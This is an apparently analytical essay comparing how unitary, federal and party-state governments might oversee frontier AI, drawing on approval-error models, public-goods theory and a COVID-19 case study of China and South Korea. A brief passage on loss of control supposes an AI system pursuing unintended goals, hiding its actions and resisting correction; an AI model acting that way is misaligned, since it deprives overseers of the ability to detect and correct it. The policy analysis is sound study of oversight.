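# How unitary, federal and party-state systems govern frontier AI risk

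## State structures and the three tasks of governing frontier AI

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. Governments have begun to write rules for these models because a model that can write software and work through problems in biology could also help someone break into a hospital's network or grow a pathogen. Some countries keep final authority in one national government, others divide it between a central government and regions under a constitution, and in China one party appoints the officials at every level. Political scientists have long debated how such differences affect public policy. Much less has been written on the newer question of whether they affect how well a state can monitor AI developers, respond to accidents and enforce its rules.

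### Unitary, federal and party-state systems

In a unitary state, the regions hold only the powers the central government grants them and can take back. France is a standard example. *Federalism as an institutional doctrine* (Da Silva, 2023) describes it as a country where one central entity has all final decision-making authority. French regions have their own elected councils and budgets, but in 2016 an ordinary national law cut the number of regions in metropolitan France from 22 to 13.

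A federal state's constitution gives its regions powers that the central government cannot remove by ordinary law. The US Congress could not merge two states the way the French parliament merged regions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003), a federation also prevents either level of government from changing the division of powers alone, and both levels govern citizens directly. *Techno-Federalism* (Wu, 2025) points out that much of the American law that applies when a product hurts someone, such as contract and tort law, is state law.

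Congress can, however, displace state laws on subjects within its constitutional powers, above all interstate commerce. This is called pre-emption. Under the anti-commandeering doctrine, though, Congress cannot order state officials to run a federal programme. Hung (2026) examines this and other constitutional limits in a study of a failed attempt to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

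A party-state is a state in which one party controls government at every level and appoints the officials who run it. China is the obvious case. The category overlaps with the others, since China is also formally unitary. UCLG's *China* (2023), a profile by the world association of local governments, describes it as a "unitary one-party socialist republic". Unlike France, China has a second chain of command, through the party. According to SNG-WOFI's *China*, a country profile from an international observatory of local government finance, a party secretary and a governor or mayor run each province, prefecture and county together. Higher party committees appoint the secretary, while the local people's congress selects the governor or mayor, often under influence from above.

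### Who spends, who administers and who decides

People make two mistakes with these labels because they treat decentralization as a single thing. Decentralization means moving authority, money or administration from the centre to lower levels, and each can move without the others.

A unitary state need not run everything from the capital. Danish regions and municipalities accounted for 61.4% of all public spending in 2020, according to SNG-WOFI's *Denmark*. That is close to the OECD's 2018 figure of 61.8% for Switzerland, a federation, and far above the 35.6% in Austria, also a federation. Danish regions run the hospitals, and municipalities run schools, elderly care and job centres. But the Danish parliament kept the power to reorganise this system. In a reform that took effect in 2007, it abolished the country's 14 counties, set up five regions without the power to tax, and merged 271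 municipalities into 98.

Britain has devolved law-making as well as money. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own legislatures, and by convention the UK Parliament legislates on devolved matters only with their consent. The House of Commons Library notes that the UK has on rare occasions taken subjects back, including state aid. In January 2023 the UK government for the first time used its power to block a Scottish bill in a devolved area. It said the bill affected how the Equality Act 2010 works, and that act is reserved to the UK Parliament. The Scottish courts upheld the block.

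China's local governments carry out central decisions but also start many policies of their own. They accounted for 72.5% of the country's public spending in 2020, a larger share than in Denmark. They have little say over taxes, and SNG-WOFI describes them in many sectors as "spending agents" of the central state. Kaicheng Luo and colleagues, in research that the Cato Institute summarised in 2025, traced 115,679 distinct policies through 3.7 million central and local documents from 2004 to 2020. They found that 82% of the policies in local governments' portfolios had begun as local initiatives.

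Xu (2011), in *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development*, calls China's system "regionally decentralized authoritarian". The centre controls careers, and the localities run most of the economy. Because promotion depends on superiors, local officials pursue whatever those superiors measure, which for decades was mainly growth. Xu also notes that officials with many tasks choose to neglect some of the goals that are harder to measure. Safety is an obvious candidate for such neglect.

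Luo and colleagues found that promotions shifted after 2013 from officials who invented new policies to officials who carried out central ones, and that the share of top-down policies in local portfolios rose by 40%. According to Bulman, the centre also uses appointments to reassert control over provinces in crisis, by sending in loyalists.

Spending figures are therefore a poor guide to who could order a company to withdraw an AI model. The OECD likewise cautions that its own figures do not capture how much decision-making power local authorities have.

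The European Union fits none of the three types. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a hybrid that many scholars would class as a confederation, an order whose members delegate powers to a weak centre and may leave, as Britain did in 2020. But it also resembles a federation, because EU regulations bind companies directly, without a national law in between. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission supervises the most general models, while national authorities handle most other uses of AI.

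### What frontier AI is and why it worries governments

Because the frontier moves, a law cannot simply list the models it covers. Legislators have mostly used proxies such as training compute, but have set different thresholds. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, starts at 10^26. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of American state bills with foreign rules, found wider disagreement over definitions and scope, and warned that such details have blocked legislation before.

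Frontier models are dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help maintainers fix them or help attackers exploit them. Both uses rely on the same skill, so a regulator cannot ban the ability to attack without also banning the ability to defend. It can at most influence who gets access, with what safeguards, and how much time defenders have before attackers catch up. Governments also want these abilities for their own security services, so the state that regulates a developer may be one of its customers.

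Biological misuse poses the same problem, because advice that helps a vaccine laboratory fix a failed culture could also help someone trying to grow a dangerous virus. Governments worry less about the number of biological attacks than about the worst one, because an engineered pathogen could spread far beyond where it was released.

Loss of human control can cause harm without a malicious user. An AI system acting with little supervision might pursue goals its operators did not intend, and hide this or resist correction. Early evidence would probably come from the developer's safety tests or its internal use of an unreleased model, so a government that examines only products on the market would see it late.

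### Why the geography of AI matters

Frontier AI is concentrated in a few places, unlike most things that regions regulate. Every province has hospitals, workplaces and roads, so it makes sense for every province to have inspectors. Tran (2026) notes in *Who Can Change Course?* that chips, data centres, research talent and patient capital are all expensive and geographically concentrated. According to a Stanford count that Tran cites, institutions based in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in or near San Francisco. In China, DeepSeek and Alibaba are both in Hangzhou.

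This leaves most regions, and most countries, with no frontier developer to inspect. The few that have one gain the jobs and tax revenue but suffer only a small part of any harm, because it falls wherever the model's users and victims are. They therefore have a reason to be lenient, though they may also be the only ones that know enough to be strict. A company that dislikes the local rules can threaten to leave, or it can choose the least demanding jurisdiction or supervisor from the start, which is called regulatory arbitrage. Such arbitrage has limits when the whole industry clusters around the same universities and few thousand engineers.

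A company can also release a new model over the internet in many countries on the same day, and regional governments have no border controls to stop it. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can copy them, and no authority can recall the copies. Intervening before release is therefore much more valuable than intervening afterward, and only governments with power over the developer can intervene that early.

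Local governments still have some power over the industry because data centres need land, water, electricity and permits, and cannot move. Harm also tends to appear locally. If a hospital suffers an AI-assisted attack, its own technicians and the nearest police force are likely to see it first.

### Monitoring, incident response and enforcement

Governing frontier AI involves three tasks, and each raises the questions of who learns first, who may act, and who can compel others.

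Monitoring means finding out what developers and their models are doing, through tests, reports, inspections or intelligence. The developer nearly always learns first, because its staff run the tests and keep the logs. An authority learns later, if the law requires a report, an inspector has the right to look, or an employee decides to talk. Companies know so much more than officials that some scholars treat them as part of the system of government. Wu argues that in both the United States and China the industry has become a co-regulator alongside central and local authorities. The right to inspect is also of little use without people who understand what they see, and Tran observes that regulators can have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them.

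Incident response is what authorities do from the first sign of a harmful event until they have contained and investigated it. The developer may not be the first to know about the event. When it must tell the authorities depends on the reporting threshold, the level of harm or danger that triggers the duty to report. A threshold of deaths or heavy damage means the report comes late, while one that includes near misses alerts officials early but also brings many reports that lead nowhere. Containing the event may require an order to suspend accounts or withdraw a model, which the office that received the report may have no power to give.

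Enforcement means making companies follow the rules through fines, orders, prosecution or shutdown. The office that can bring a case is often not the one that found the breach. To compel a company, a government also needs some hold over it, such as staff, servers, money or customers within its jurisdiction. If a developer has no staff or servers in a country, the government there can do little more than threaten to close its market to the developer.

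A hypothetical case shows how the answers might vary. Suppose a developer finds that criminals have used its model to break into hospitals in three other regions. In a federal state, the developer may have to report to its home region under that region's law, while each hospital reports to a different regional office and the national cyber agency hears from only some of them, or none. In a unitary state, a single ministry could in principle receive every report and act on it, but the same gap would open if the health regulator and the cyber agency, both in the capital, did not share information. In a party-state, the centre could order almost any remedy once it knew, and the weak point would be the local official who has to report the problem to superiors. Theorists have built formal models of errors and information around these expectations, but evidence is needed to show whether real states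 behave this way.

### How little research there is

There is little direct evidence on how state structure affects the governance of frontier AI. In May 2026 the Forum of Federations, an international organisation that studies federal government, brought 17 experts from nine countries to Washington to discuss AI and federalism. The resulting report, *Governing AI in Federal Systems* (Whittington, Thomas and Clinch, 2026), calls the subject "currently underexplored". The workshop dealt mostly with how governments adopt AI in public services, uneven capacity between regions, and the gap between national strategies and what local offices can do. It did not focus on dangerous capabilities in frontier models. The report also notes that many of the challenges, including safety and security, arise under any system, "whether federal or unitary", which is a reason not to expect structure to explain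 much.

The academic literature is young and focuses heavily on the United States. *Federalism & Algorithms*, an American law article, describes itself as the first study of AI federalism. Hung draws on American examples from telecommunications, self-driving cars and data privacy. Wu criticizes earlier scholarship for looking almost entirely at central governments, and looks beyond them in the United States and China but does not cover unitary democracies. Companies have also entered the debate. OpenAI, which would have to obey any resulting federal law, argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that Congress should copy the frontier AI laws written by California, New York and Illinois.

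Tran comes closer to comparing systems, covering the United States, China, and France within the EU. Tran looked for records that trace a warning from the person who raised it, through an authority with the power to respond, to an actual correction. Comparable records were lacking for all three countries. The sources were mainly in English, a particular weakness for the evidence on China. Tran treats missing evidence as an open question, not as proof that a country cannot correct its mistakes.

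### Why cases, and what they cannot settle

Statistics offer little help here because only a few countries have frontier developers and serious incidents are still too few to compare. Older fields have longer records, including inquiries into epidemics, bank failures and industrial accidents that set out, sometimes hour by hour, what officials knew and were allowed to do. Each field resembles frontier AI in some way. Infections cross regional borders quickly, large banks are few and operate in many jurisdictions, and the operator of a nuclear plant knows more about it than any inspector. But none matches frontier AI in every respect, so a lesson from banking, for example, needs to be justified before it is applied to AI.

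The harder problem is that countries with different state structures also differ in other ways. China and the United States differ in their courts, press and income per head as well as in how they divide power. Denmark is unitary, but it is also small and rich, and if it handles a crisis well, any of these might be the reason. Public trust matters because people and firms report problems sooner to authorities they trust, and expertise matters because officials must be able to assess those reports. Political will varies even between countries with the same type of constitution. Whittington and colleagues give the example of Germany, where AI is a lower priority than economic growth and territorial security.

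Countries also do not get their structures at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes federations such as India, Belgium and Spain as formerly unitary states that devolved powers to calm regional unrest. If such a country later coordinates badly, the old divisions may have caused both its federal constitution and the poor coordination.

Cases can reduce this problem but not remove it. Comparing one country before and after a reform holds much of its wealth and culture steady, which is why changes like China's recentralization after 2013 are useful. Following a single warning step by step also helps. Tran distinguishes four ways a warning can fail: nobody records it, the record never reaches a decision-maker, it reaches someone without the authority to act, or someone with the authority reads it and does nothing. Misplaced authority explains the third failure well. The fourth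 usually has more to do with willingness to act, and a different constitution might not have changed it.

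## Why the division of power could matter

How a state divides power could affect its control of frontier AI in at least four ways. The division can determine how many officials must approve a model and how many people must pass on a warning before it reaches someone who can act. It also affects whether the government that pays for a precaution gets the benefit, and whether one office can try a different approach or step in when another fails. Economists and political scientists had theories about all four long before frontier AI existed.

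### Errors of approval

People who review projects reject some good ones and accept some bad ones. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) show that the number of these mistakes depends on how an organization arranges its reviewers. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower office and then a higher office accept it. In a polyarchy, two firms judge projects independently, and one can accept a project that the other rejects. If each reviewer accepts a project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p).

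Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer approves an unsafe AI model with probability 0.2 and a safe one with probability 0.9. If two such reviewers judge independently and both must approve, an unsafe model passes with probability 0.04 and a safe one with probability 0.81. If one approval is enough, those probabilities rise to 0.36 and 0.99.

| Rule (illustrative numbers) | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass |
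|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 90% |
| Both of two must agree | 4% | 81% |
| Either of two is enough | 36% | 99% |
| Two of three must agree | 10% | 97% |
| Both must agree, but half of cases share their errors | 12% | 86% |

The choice between requiring both approvals and accepting either one matters only when the reviewers disagree. If 90 of 100 models were safe, then with the same probabilities the reviewers would disagree about roughly 16 safe models and three unsafe ones. Accepting either approval would let all of these through, which makes sense only if the harm from an unsafe model is less than about five times the benefit from a safe one. A government worried about an engineered pandemic would estimate the harm at far more than five times the benefit, so it should want both approvals.

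Decentralization can make a system more likely to accept bad projects or more likely to reject good ones, depending on whether independent units have the power to accept projects or to veto them. Sah and Stiglitz call the polyarchy decentralized and the hierarchy centralized, but they also show that the result flips when the independent units hold vetoes. A project that either of two units can veto has the same odds of going ahead as one that needs both approvals. A federation can work in either way. If a developer may release a model nationwide once any state has approved it, each extra state gives an unsafe model another chance to pass. If every state can ban the model, and the developer wants to sell one version everywhere, each extra state adds another veto. With ten states and the same illustrative probabilities, an unsafe model would pass 89% of the time under the first rule, and a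 safe one would pass only 35% of the time under the veto rule.

Vetoes also require more communication. Sah and Stiglitz note that a unit with a veto must tell the others which projects it has rejected, while a firm in a polyarchy need not tell anyone. A state that finds a dangerous flaw in a model but doesn't tell other states protects, at most, its own residents.

A rule can require more than one approval without requiring unanimity. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, studied how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require. In the illustrative example, a majority vote among three reviewers makes fewer errors than a single reviewer on both unsafe and safe models, but it requires two more reviews.

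This arithmetic assumes that reviewers make their errors independently, as Sah and Stiglitz state in a footnote. AI regulators' errors would often be correlated, because the developer runs most of the tests and writes the reports that regulators read. Suppose that two reviewers rely on the same company evidence in half of all cases, and so reach the same verdict, but judge independently in the other half. If both must approve a model, an unsafe one now passes with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12, three times the earlier figure. If they always relied on the same evidence, the probability would be 0.2 and the second reviewer would add nothing. One regulator with its own access to the model may therefore be more useful than several that read the same report.

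Reviewers may also relax when they know that someone will check their work. In their model, Sah and Stiglitz find that a hierarchy's offices should each use a looser standard than a polyarchy's firms, since a tight standard at both levels would reject too many good projects. Looser standards are sensible if the offices set them together, but dangerous if each office relaxes on its own because it trusts the other. Two reviewers who each passed 45% of unsafe models would together let through about 20%, no better than the single strict reviewer in the example.

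### Bad news moving up a chain

Sah and Stiglitz describe communication as "always imperfect". In their hierarchy, the lower office passes on its verdict but not the evidence behind it. A warning that must pass through several offices can lose more information at each step, or stop altogether.

Suppose a hospital discovers an AI-assisted attack and tells the county, which tells the city, which tells the province, which tells the national ministry. If each of these four hand-offs succeeds with probability 0.8, again an illustrative figure, the news reaches the ministry with probability 0.8⁴, or 41% of the time. An equally reliable direct line from the hospital to the ministry would deliver it 80% of the time. If both routes existed and failed independently, at least one report would arrive 88% of the time. Adding a direct line that worked only half the time would still raise the original 41%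 to 70%.

Local officials may have good reasons to keep quiet about problems. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a subordinate who knows more than a superior and wants something different may not act or report faithfully. If a local AI company caused an accident, reporting it could lose an official a promotion and the town tax revenue. Officials have no such reason to withhold good news. Silence therefore gives the ministry little reassurance. If one region in ten has a serious problem, and the ministry hears of such problems 41% of the time, silence from a region lowers the chance of a problem there only from 10% to about 6%.

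This problem should be worst in a party-state, where superiors control promotions. An American governor does not owe the job to the president and has less to fear from admitting a failure. But a governor may have no duty to tell the federal government anything, so it can still be left uninformed. A unitary government can impose a duty to report by ordinary law, though it may not think to do so until after an accident.

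Part of the chain is also the same everywhere, because it lies inside the company. A tester who finds that a model hides its actions may have to convince a manager, who has to convince an executive, before any government hears about it. All three types of state could shorten this part of the chain by passing a law that protects employees who go directly to a regulator. News can also travel outside the official chain, through newspapers and courts, but much less easily in China, where the party controls both.

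Intermediate offices filter out false alarms as well as true ones, so under direct reporting the ministry would have to separate the two itself.

### Harm that crosses borders

The economist Wallace Oates set out the standard case for local provision of public services in 1972. *Optimal fiscal federalism* summarises his argument as a trade-off. A central government provides the same level of a service everywhere, so if one town wants two parks and another wants eight, giving each town five satisfies neither. Local governments can match what their residents want, but they ignore the benefits that spill over to their neighbours. Oates's "decentralization theorem" holds that local provision is better when there are no spillovers. The Forum of Federations' *Assignment of responsibilities and fiscal federalism* draws the usual practical conclusion that local governments should provide goods that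 only their own residents use and the central government should provide national ones.

Safety precautions at a frontier AI company are hard to classify as a local matter. Suppose a precaution would cost the company's home region $10 million in lost jobs and taxes and prevent $100 million of harm, spread evenly over fifty regions. The home region would avoid only $2 million of harm and lose $8 million overall, so it has a reason to refuse the precaution even though the country as a whole would gain $90 million.

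Larger spillovers can also strengthen the case for local control. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) shows that this can happen when local governments would spend more on a public good than the centre would, because outsiders share in the gain. American AI law might turn out this way. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, many frontier developers are likely to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers live, as global companies did with the EU's data protection law. Strict rules in California could then protect people in states with no AI law, as long as developers still cannot easily leave California and Congress does not replace its rules with weaker ones.

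The economist Jack Hirshleifer asked in 1983 what happens when the level of protection depends on how individual efforts combine. One example was a low-lying island where each resident builds a section of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest section, so building the other sections higher adds no protection. *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to the paper, gives the formula as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution and X is the protection everyone gets. Economists call this kind of protection a weakest-link good.

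If AI safety works like the sea wall, the number of jurisdictions matters a great deal. Suppose each jurisdiction independently has a 95% chance of having adequate rules. The chance that all of them do is then 90% for two jurisdictions (0.95²) but only 8% for fifty (0.95⁵⁰). If all fifty copied the same law, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance would be 95%.

For decisions before release, a number close to two seems to fit frontier AI better, because few governments have power over the leading developers. But two is reassuring only if 0.95 is realistic for both governments, and competition between the United States and China gives each a reason to be less careful. Once a developer has published a model's weights, even fifty is too low, because a criminal can run a copy from any country.

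Defence against attacks is somewhere in between. A province with a poor cyber agency puts its own hospitals at risk, and perhaps its neighbours' through shared suppliers, but it does not make every hospital in the country equally vulnerable. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) treats Hirshleifer's cases as extremes and adds "weaker-link" goods between them, for which low contributors matter more than high ones but do not alone determine the outcome. Cyber defence is closer to a weaker-link good than to the sea wall.

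Testing may be close to the opposite extreme, which Hirshleifer called best-shot. The largest single effort determines the result, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough. If one competent laboratory discovers that a model can help someone make a pathogen, and shares the finding, other governments gain little by repeating the work. But each government would prefer that another pay for the laboratory. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed the theory's prediction that people free ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot ones. This suggests that central funding matters more for testing than for duties that a region would itself suffer from neglecting.

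### Experiment, rivalry and backup

Supporters of federalism often call states laboratories for policy. The metaphor comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in a 1932 Supreme Court case about an Oklahoma law. The law required ice makers to obtain a licence, which the state's Corporation Commission could refuse where a town already had enough ice. The Court struck it down. Brandeis praised the freedom of a state to try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country" (quoted in the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*). Conversable Economist's *States as the Laboratories of Democracy* (2015) notes the irony that this famous defence of state experiments comes from the losing side.

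Oklahoma's ice licensing met the condition about risk because, had it gone badly, people in Oklahoma would have been the ones paying too much for ice. If a state's frontier AI law fails, the victims may live anywhere.

The rarity of disasters also makes it hard to compare states' laws by their results. Suppose that one state's law allows a serious accident with probability 5% a year and another's cuts the risk to 2.5%. There is a 46% chance that neither state has an accident in ten years, and their accident records would then not show which law is better. States can still learn from each other about things that happen often, such as how many incident reports companies file and how much compliance costs. A unitary government or a party-state can run policy trials too, and Wu (2025) notes that China's local governments have been important in experimenting with AI policy under central authority.

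Competition between regions can improve rules or weaken them. A region might attract companies by having a quick and competent regulator, or by having a lax one. Banking offers some evidence, since economists have measured how differently American state and federal supervisors treat the same banks.

Regions can also serve as backups for one another. Hung argues that having many jurisdictions oversee AI makes regulation more resilient. The political scientist Martin Landau made the general argument in a 1969 article on duplication and overlap in government. It begins with an airliner that landed safely despite a damaged rudder, because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) quotes a passage in which Landau uses a theorem of the mathematician John von Neumann to argue that an organization can be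 more reliable than any of its parts. Farnam Street quotes an example from the political scientist Jonathan Bendor, in which each brake circuit in a car fails one time in ten. Two independent circuits would then both fail one time in 100, and three would all fail one time in 1,000.

Landau also thought streamlining was risky in itself. An organization with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors, according to a passage in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). This counts against putting all frontier AI oversight in one office, whether or not the country is unitary. Three independent offices that each notice a hidden fault half the time would together notice it 87.5% of the time. But if all three only read the company's own report, the figure would stay at 50%.

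The political scientist Scott Sagan has raised this objection about guarding nuclear sites. The Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* quotes his point that the theory works for independent components, and warns that redundancy can make an organization less reliable. Guards who assume others are watching may watch less closely, much like reviewers who expect a second check. Backup alarms also produce more false alarms. In the earlier example, only 73% of safe models would pass if any of three regulators could block a model. Bednar (2012), in *Redundancy*, describes the same trade-off in federations, where safeguards that act too rarely invite opportunism and ones that punish too often frustrate the members.

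Daniel Treisman, in *The Architecture of Government* (2007), doubts that these arguments make a general case for or against decentralization. He examined about a dozen common arguments, using formal models where they helped, and found that some were invalid and others held only under conditions too complicated to observe. Empirical studies had produced almost no robust findings either. Treisman also distinguishes administrative decentralization, in which the centre can overrule its agents, from political decentralization, in which locally chosen officials have the final say on some questions. Lewis (2009), reviewing the book, notes that several benefits claimed for political decentralization require only administrative decentralization, which a unitary state can have.

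That is a strong objection to the claim that federalism itself makes AI safer. A unitary government can set up regional inspectors, let them run pilots, and give them direct access to a minister. But it cannot guarantee that a regional regulator can stay strict after the national government decides to be lenient. On the other hand, it can overrule a lenient region, which a federal government might not be able to do. Lewis thinks Treisman undersells the book, because it shows how to work through the trade-offs in a particular case even if no general rule exists.

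### Centralizing rules on AI

Aubrecht and Kovač, in *AI Regulation*, attempt this kind of case-by-case analysis for AI, comparing the United States and the European Union. They use six criteria from the law-and-economics scholar Roger Van den Bergh. Three favour decentralization: preferences differ from place to place, lower levels of government have information that the centre lacks, and governments learn from each other's experiments. The other three favour centralization: harm crosses borders, a single regulator can spread its costs over more cases, and jurisdictions may otherwise compete by weakening their rules.

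The criteria lead to different answers for different uses of AI. Aubrecht and Kovač point out that farming regions and cities may want different things from AI, and that local customs should affect its use in public places and courts. These are good reasons for local rules on facial recognition or school software, but weak reasons for fifty different rules on models that could help make a pathogen, since few voters anywhere want that help to be available. Local knowledge also matters less for frontier models, except in the few places where developers work or where an attack happens.

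The reasons to centralize are stronger for frontier AI. Aubrecht and Kovač expect governments to need their own sophisticated, constantly updated monitoring systems, and think a central authority could build these more cheaply. They also see a high risk of damaging competition, because software crosses borders easily. They recommend a "smart mix" in which the central government handles the most dangerous risks and lower levels remain free to experiment with the rest.

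The working paper argues that the EU's centralized approach may lock Europe into one model of regulation, and that the American approach will produce more new ideas but also a higher risk of rare, very damaging accidents. These arguments rest on theory rather than measurement, and parts of the paper's description of current law are out of date. Its criteria also cannot show whether a central regulator will be competent or willing to act. If a national government takes over AI safety from a state that was acting on it and then does little, the country is worse off than before.

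### Predictions that cases can test

The theories make different predictions, so real events can support some over others. In an epidemic, if career worries are the main reason officials withhold bad news, a party-state should learn of the outbreak late and then act quickly, while a federal state should get reports from several places but respond unevenly. If direct reporting channels matter more, a country that added one after an earlier outbreak should get warnings sooner, even if its constitution stayed the same.

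Banks with two supervisors offer a test of Landau's argument. If backup works, one supervisor should often catch what the other missed. If they share the same evidence, or each relies on the other, both should miss the same failing banks. If rivalry weakens the rules, banks should also move toward the more lenient supervisor.

Coal mining can show whether local officials are lenient because the harm falls on outsiders or for other reasons, since most of the people killed are local workers. If officials are lenient even there, the cause is more likely to be jobs, taxes or bribes. Central inspectors might then be stricter, but they might also know less about conditions underground.

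Treisman's doubts also imply that countries with the same structure should differ about as much as countries with different ones. Britain and South Korea are both unitary states with active AI policies. If they monitor developers, handle incidents and enforce rules in very different ways, then much of how countries govern AI depends on something other than the division of power.

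## COVID-19 in China, South Korea and the United States

Between late December 2019 and early March 2020, COVID-19 required officials in China, South Korea and the United States to notice a new virus, judge uncertain evidence and act before hospitals filled up. China, a party-state, had the hardest task because nobody yet knew what the disease was. After Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, any well-equipped laboratory could design a test. South Korea, a unitary state, and the United States, a federation, both confirmed their first case on 20 January.

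### The alarm China built after SARS

SARS, a lung disease caused by a related coronavirus, spread from southern China in 2002 and 2003 while local governments hid cases. Disease reports then moved up the hierarchy once a month, one level at a time. On 1 January 2004 China launched an online system to prevent a repeat. Lv, Luo and Duckett (2021), in *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses*, explain that a case entered at a hospital goes into a national database open to the National Health Commission (the health ministry) and the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC). A 2015 standard gave hospitals two hours to report an unknown infectious disease. A former deputy director of the China CDC puts the cost at 730 million yuan, about $105 million, in the South China Morning Post's *Why did China's multimillion-dollar early warning system fail?*

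China also rehearsed for an imported infectious disease in a national exercise in July 2019, which the political scientist Dali Yang describes in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (2026). More than 8,200 officials took part online, according to a New York Times investigation that the NZ Herald republished. That spring George Gao, the head of the China CDC, had said he was very confident that nothing like SARS would happen again.

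Case reporting to Beijing was less direct than it appeared. Lv and colleagues note that doctors could not enter cases themselves. An office in each hospital entered them, and hospitals took orders from local leaders. The two-hour deadline had no legal force, and the China CDC, which ran the system, could not give orders to hospitals or even to local disease-control centres. A 2007 law also put local governments in charge of every health emergency below the most serious of four levels, including deciding when to warn the public. In those emergencies, the National Health Commission could only advise.

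### Wuhan in December and January

By late December doctors in Wuhan, a city of 11 million people in Hubei province, were seeing patients with an unexplained pneumonia. Hospitals phoned the local disease-control office instead of entering the cases online. Several laboratories had examined samples and found a virus similar to SARS, according to *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caixin. On 30 December the city's health commission ordered hospitals to email it their cases by 4 p.m. Gao learned of the outbreak that day from social media.

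The city announced 27 cases on 31 December and the next day closed the seafood market where many of the patients had worked. Officials then counted patients as cases only if they had been in contact with the market, a condition that was not in the national experts' protocol. This excluded patients who had caught the disease from a relative, and so removed the evidence of spread between people that officials most needed. Hospitals also needed approval from the city and provincial health commissions before they could enter a confirmed case in the national system.

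Wuhan reported no new cases between 5 and 17 January. The city and Hubei province held their annual political meetings from 6 to 17 January, and Lv and colleagues link the lack of reported cases to these meetings. Leaders' careers depended mainly on economic growth and social stability, so announcing an outbreak during the meetings would have hurt them. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat. On 18 January, a Wuhan neighbourhood went ahead with a New Year banquet for thousands of families, three days after the head of the National Health Commission had suggested limiting mass gatherings.

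This fits the prediction that bad news gets lost as it passes up a chain of officials who depend on their superiors for promotion. But concealment by local officials explains only part of the delay. The China specialist Michael Swaine (2020) points out that expert teams from Beijing also failed to see how serious the outbreak was. On 3 January, according to Caixin, the National Health Commission itself ordered laboratories not to publish anything about the disease without permission. The Associated Press later reported that the commission's head privately warned provincial officials on 14 January that the outbreak was the worst challenge since SARS. The public heard nothing comparable for six days. Wuhan's mayor told state television that he could release information only with authorisation. He had a motive to share the blame, but the order of 3 January makes his claim plausible.

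Some of the pressure to act came from outside this hierarchy. Yang describes experts from Hong Kong and Taiwan who visited Wuhan in mid-January and asked pointed questions about particular cases. Thailand and Japan found infected travellers at about the same time, and these few cases implied a much larger outbreak in Wuhan than the city had admitted. On 20 January the central government confirmed that the virus was spreading between people.

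### What the delay cost

China then moved quickly. On 23 January it closed Wuhan's public transport and stopped travel out of the city, and other cities in Hubei followed within days (Bushman, Worby and colleagues, 2021, *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 before and after symptom onset*). By late February, about 760 million people were living under some form of lockdown, according to the political science site Good Authority. More than 42,000 medical workers travelled to Hubei from other provinces.

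*An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days* estimates that each infected person infected 3.15 others on average before 23 January, and 0.04 once nearly all the measures were in place. In the first stage, the average was still 3.05 in the group of provinces that acted slowest, against 0.97 in the group that acted fastest. Provinces could therefore still lag behind a central order, though only briefly.

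In *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (*Nature*, 2020), Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues simulated the epidemic in 340 Chinese cities to estimate what earlier action would have achieved. Phone location data from the internet company Baidu showed how many people moved between cities and how much contact within cities fell after the lockdowns. The researchers used the time patients took to reach isolation as a measure of how quickly cases were detected. They first simulated the epidemic as it happened, which gave about 114,000 cases by the end of February. They then reran the model with the whole package of measures moved to earlier dates.

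Starting one week earlier would have cut cases by 66%, to roughly 39,000. Starting two weeks earlier would have cut them by 86%, to 16,000, and three weeks by 95%, to 6,000. The model assumes that people would have reduced travel and contact just as sharply on the earlier dates, when few had heard of the disease, and that a government would have acted on what it then knew. On 2 January, three weeks before the lockdown, Wuhan had announced a few dozen cases, and no government is likely to close a city of 11 million on that evidence. By 16 January, one week before the lockdown, provincial officials had received the private warning. The 66% figure is therefore the better estimate of the share of cases due to secrecy, though it still assumes that leaders would have acted at once.

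### South Korea after MERS

South Korea could also learn from a recent failure. In May 2015 a traveller brought MERS, another disease caused by a coronavirus, back from the Middle East. The infection spread through crowded hospitals, and the government refused to name them for more than two weeks. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38.

Parliament then changed the law on infectious diseases. It required the government to tell the public where patients had been during a serious outbreak, and let investigators obtain phone location and card payment records. The government raised the rank of its disease-control agency and created a fast route for approving diagnostic tests in an emergency.

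The agency used that route within days of the first COVID-19 case. On 27 January 2020 it called test makers to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station, shared its testing method and promised quick approval. The first company, Kogene Biotech, received approval on 4 February, and others followed. When a large outbreak began at a church in Daegu two weeks later, laboratories could already test thousands of people a day. Daily new cases peaked at 909 on 29 February and fell below 100 by mid-March, without a national lockdown.

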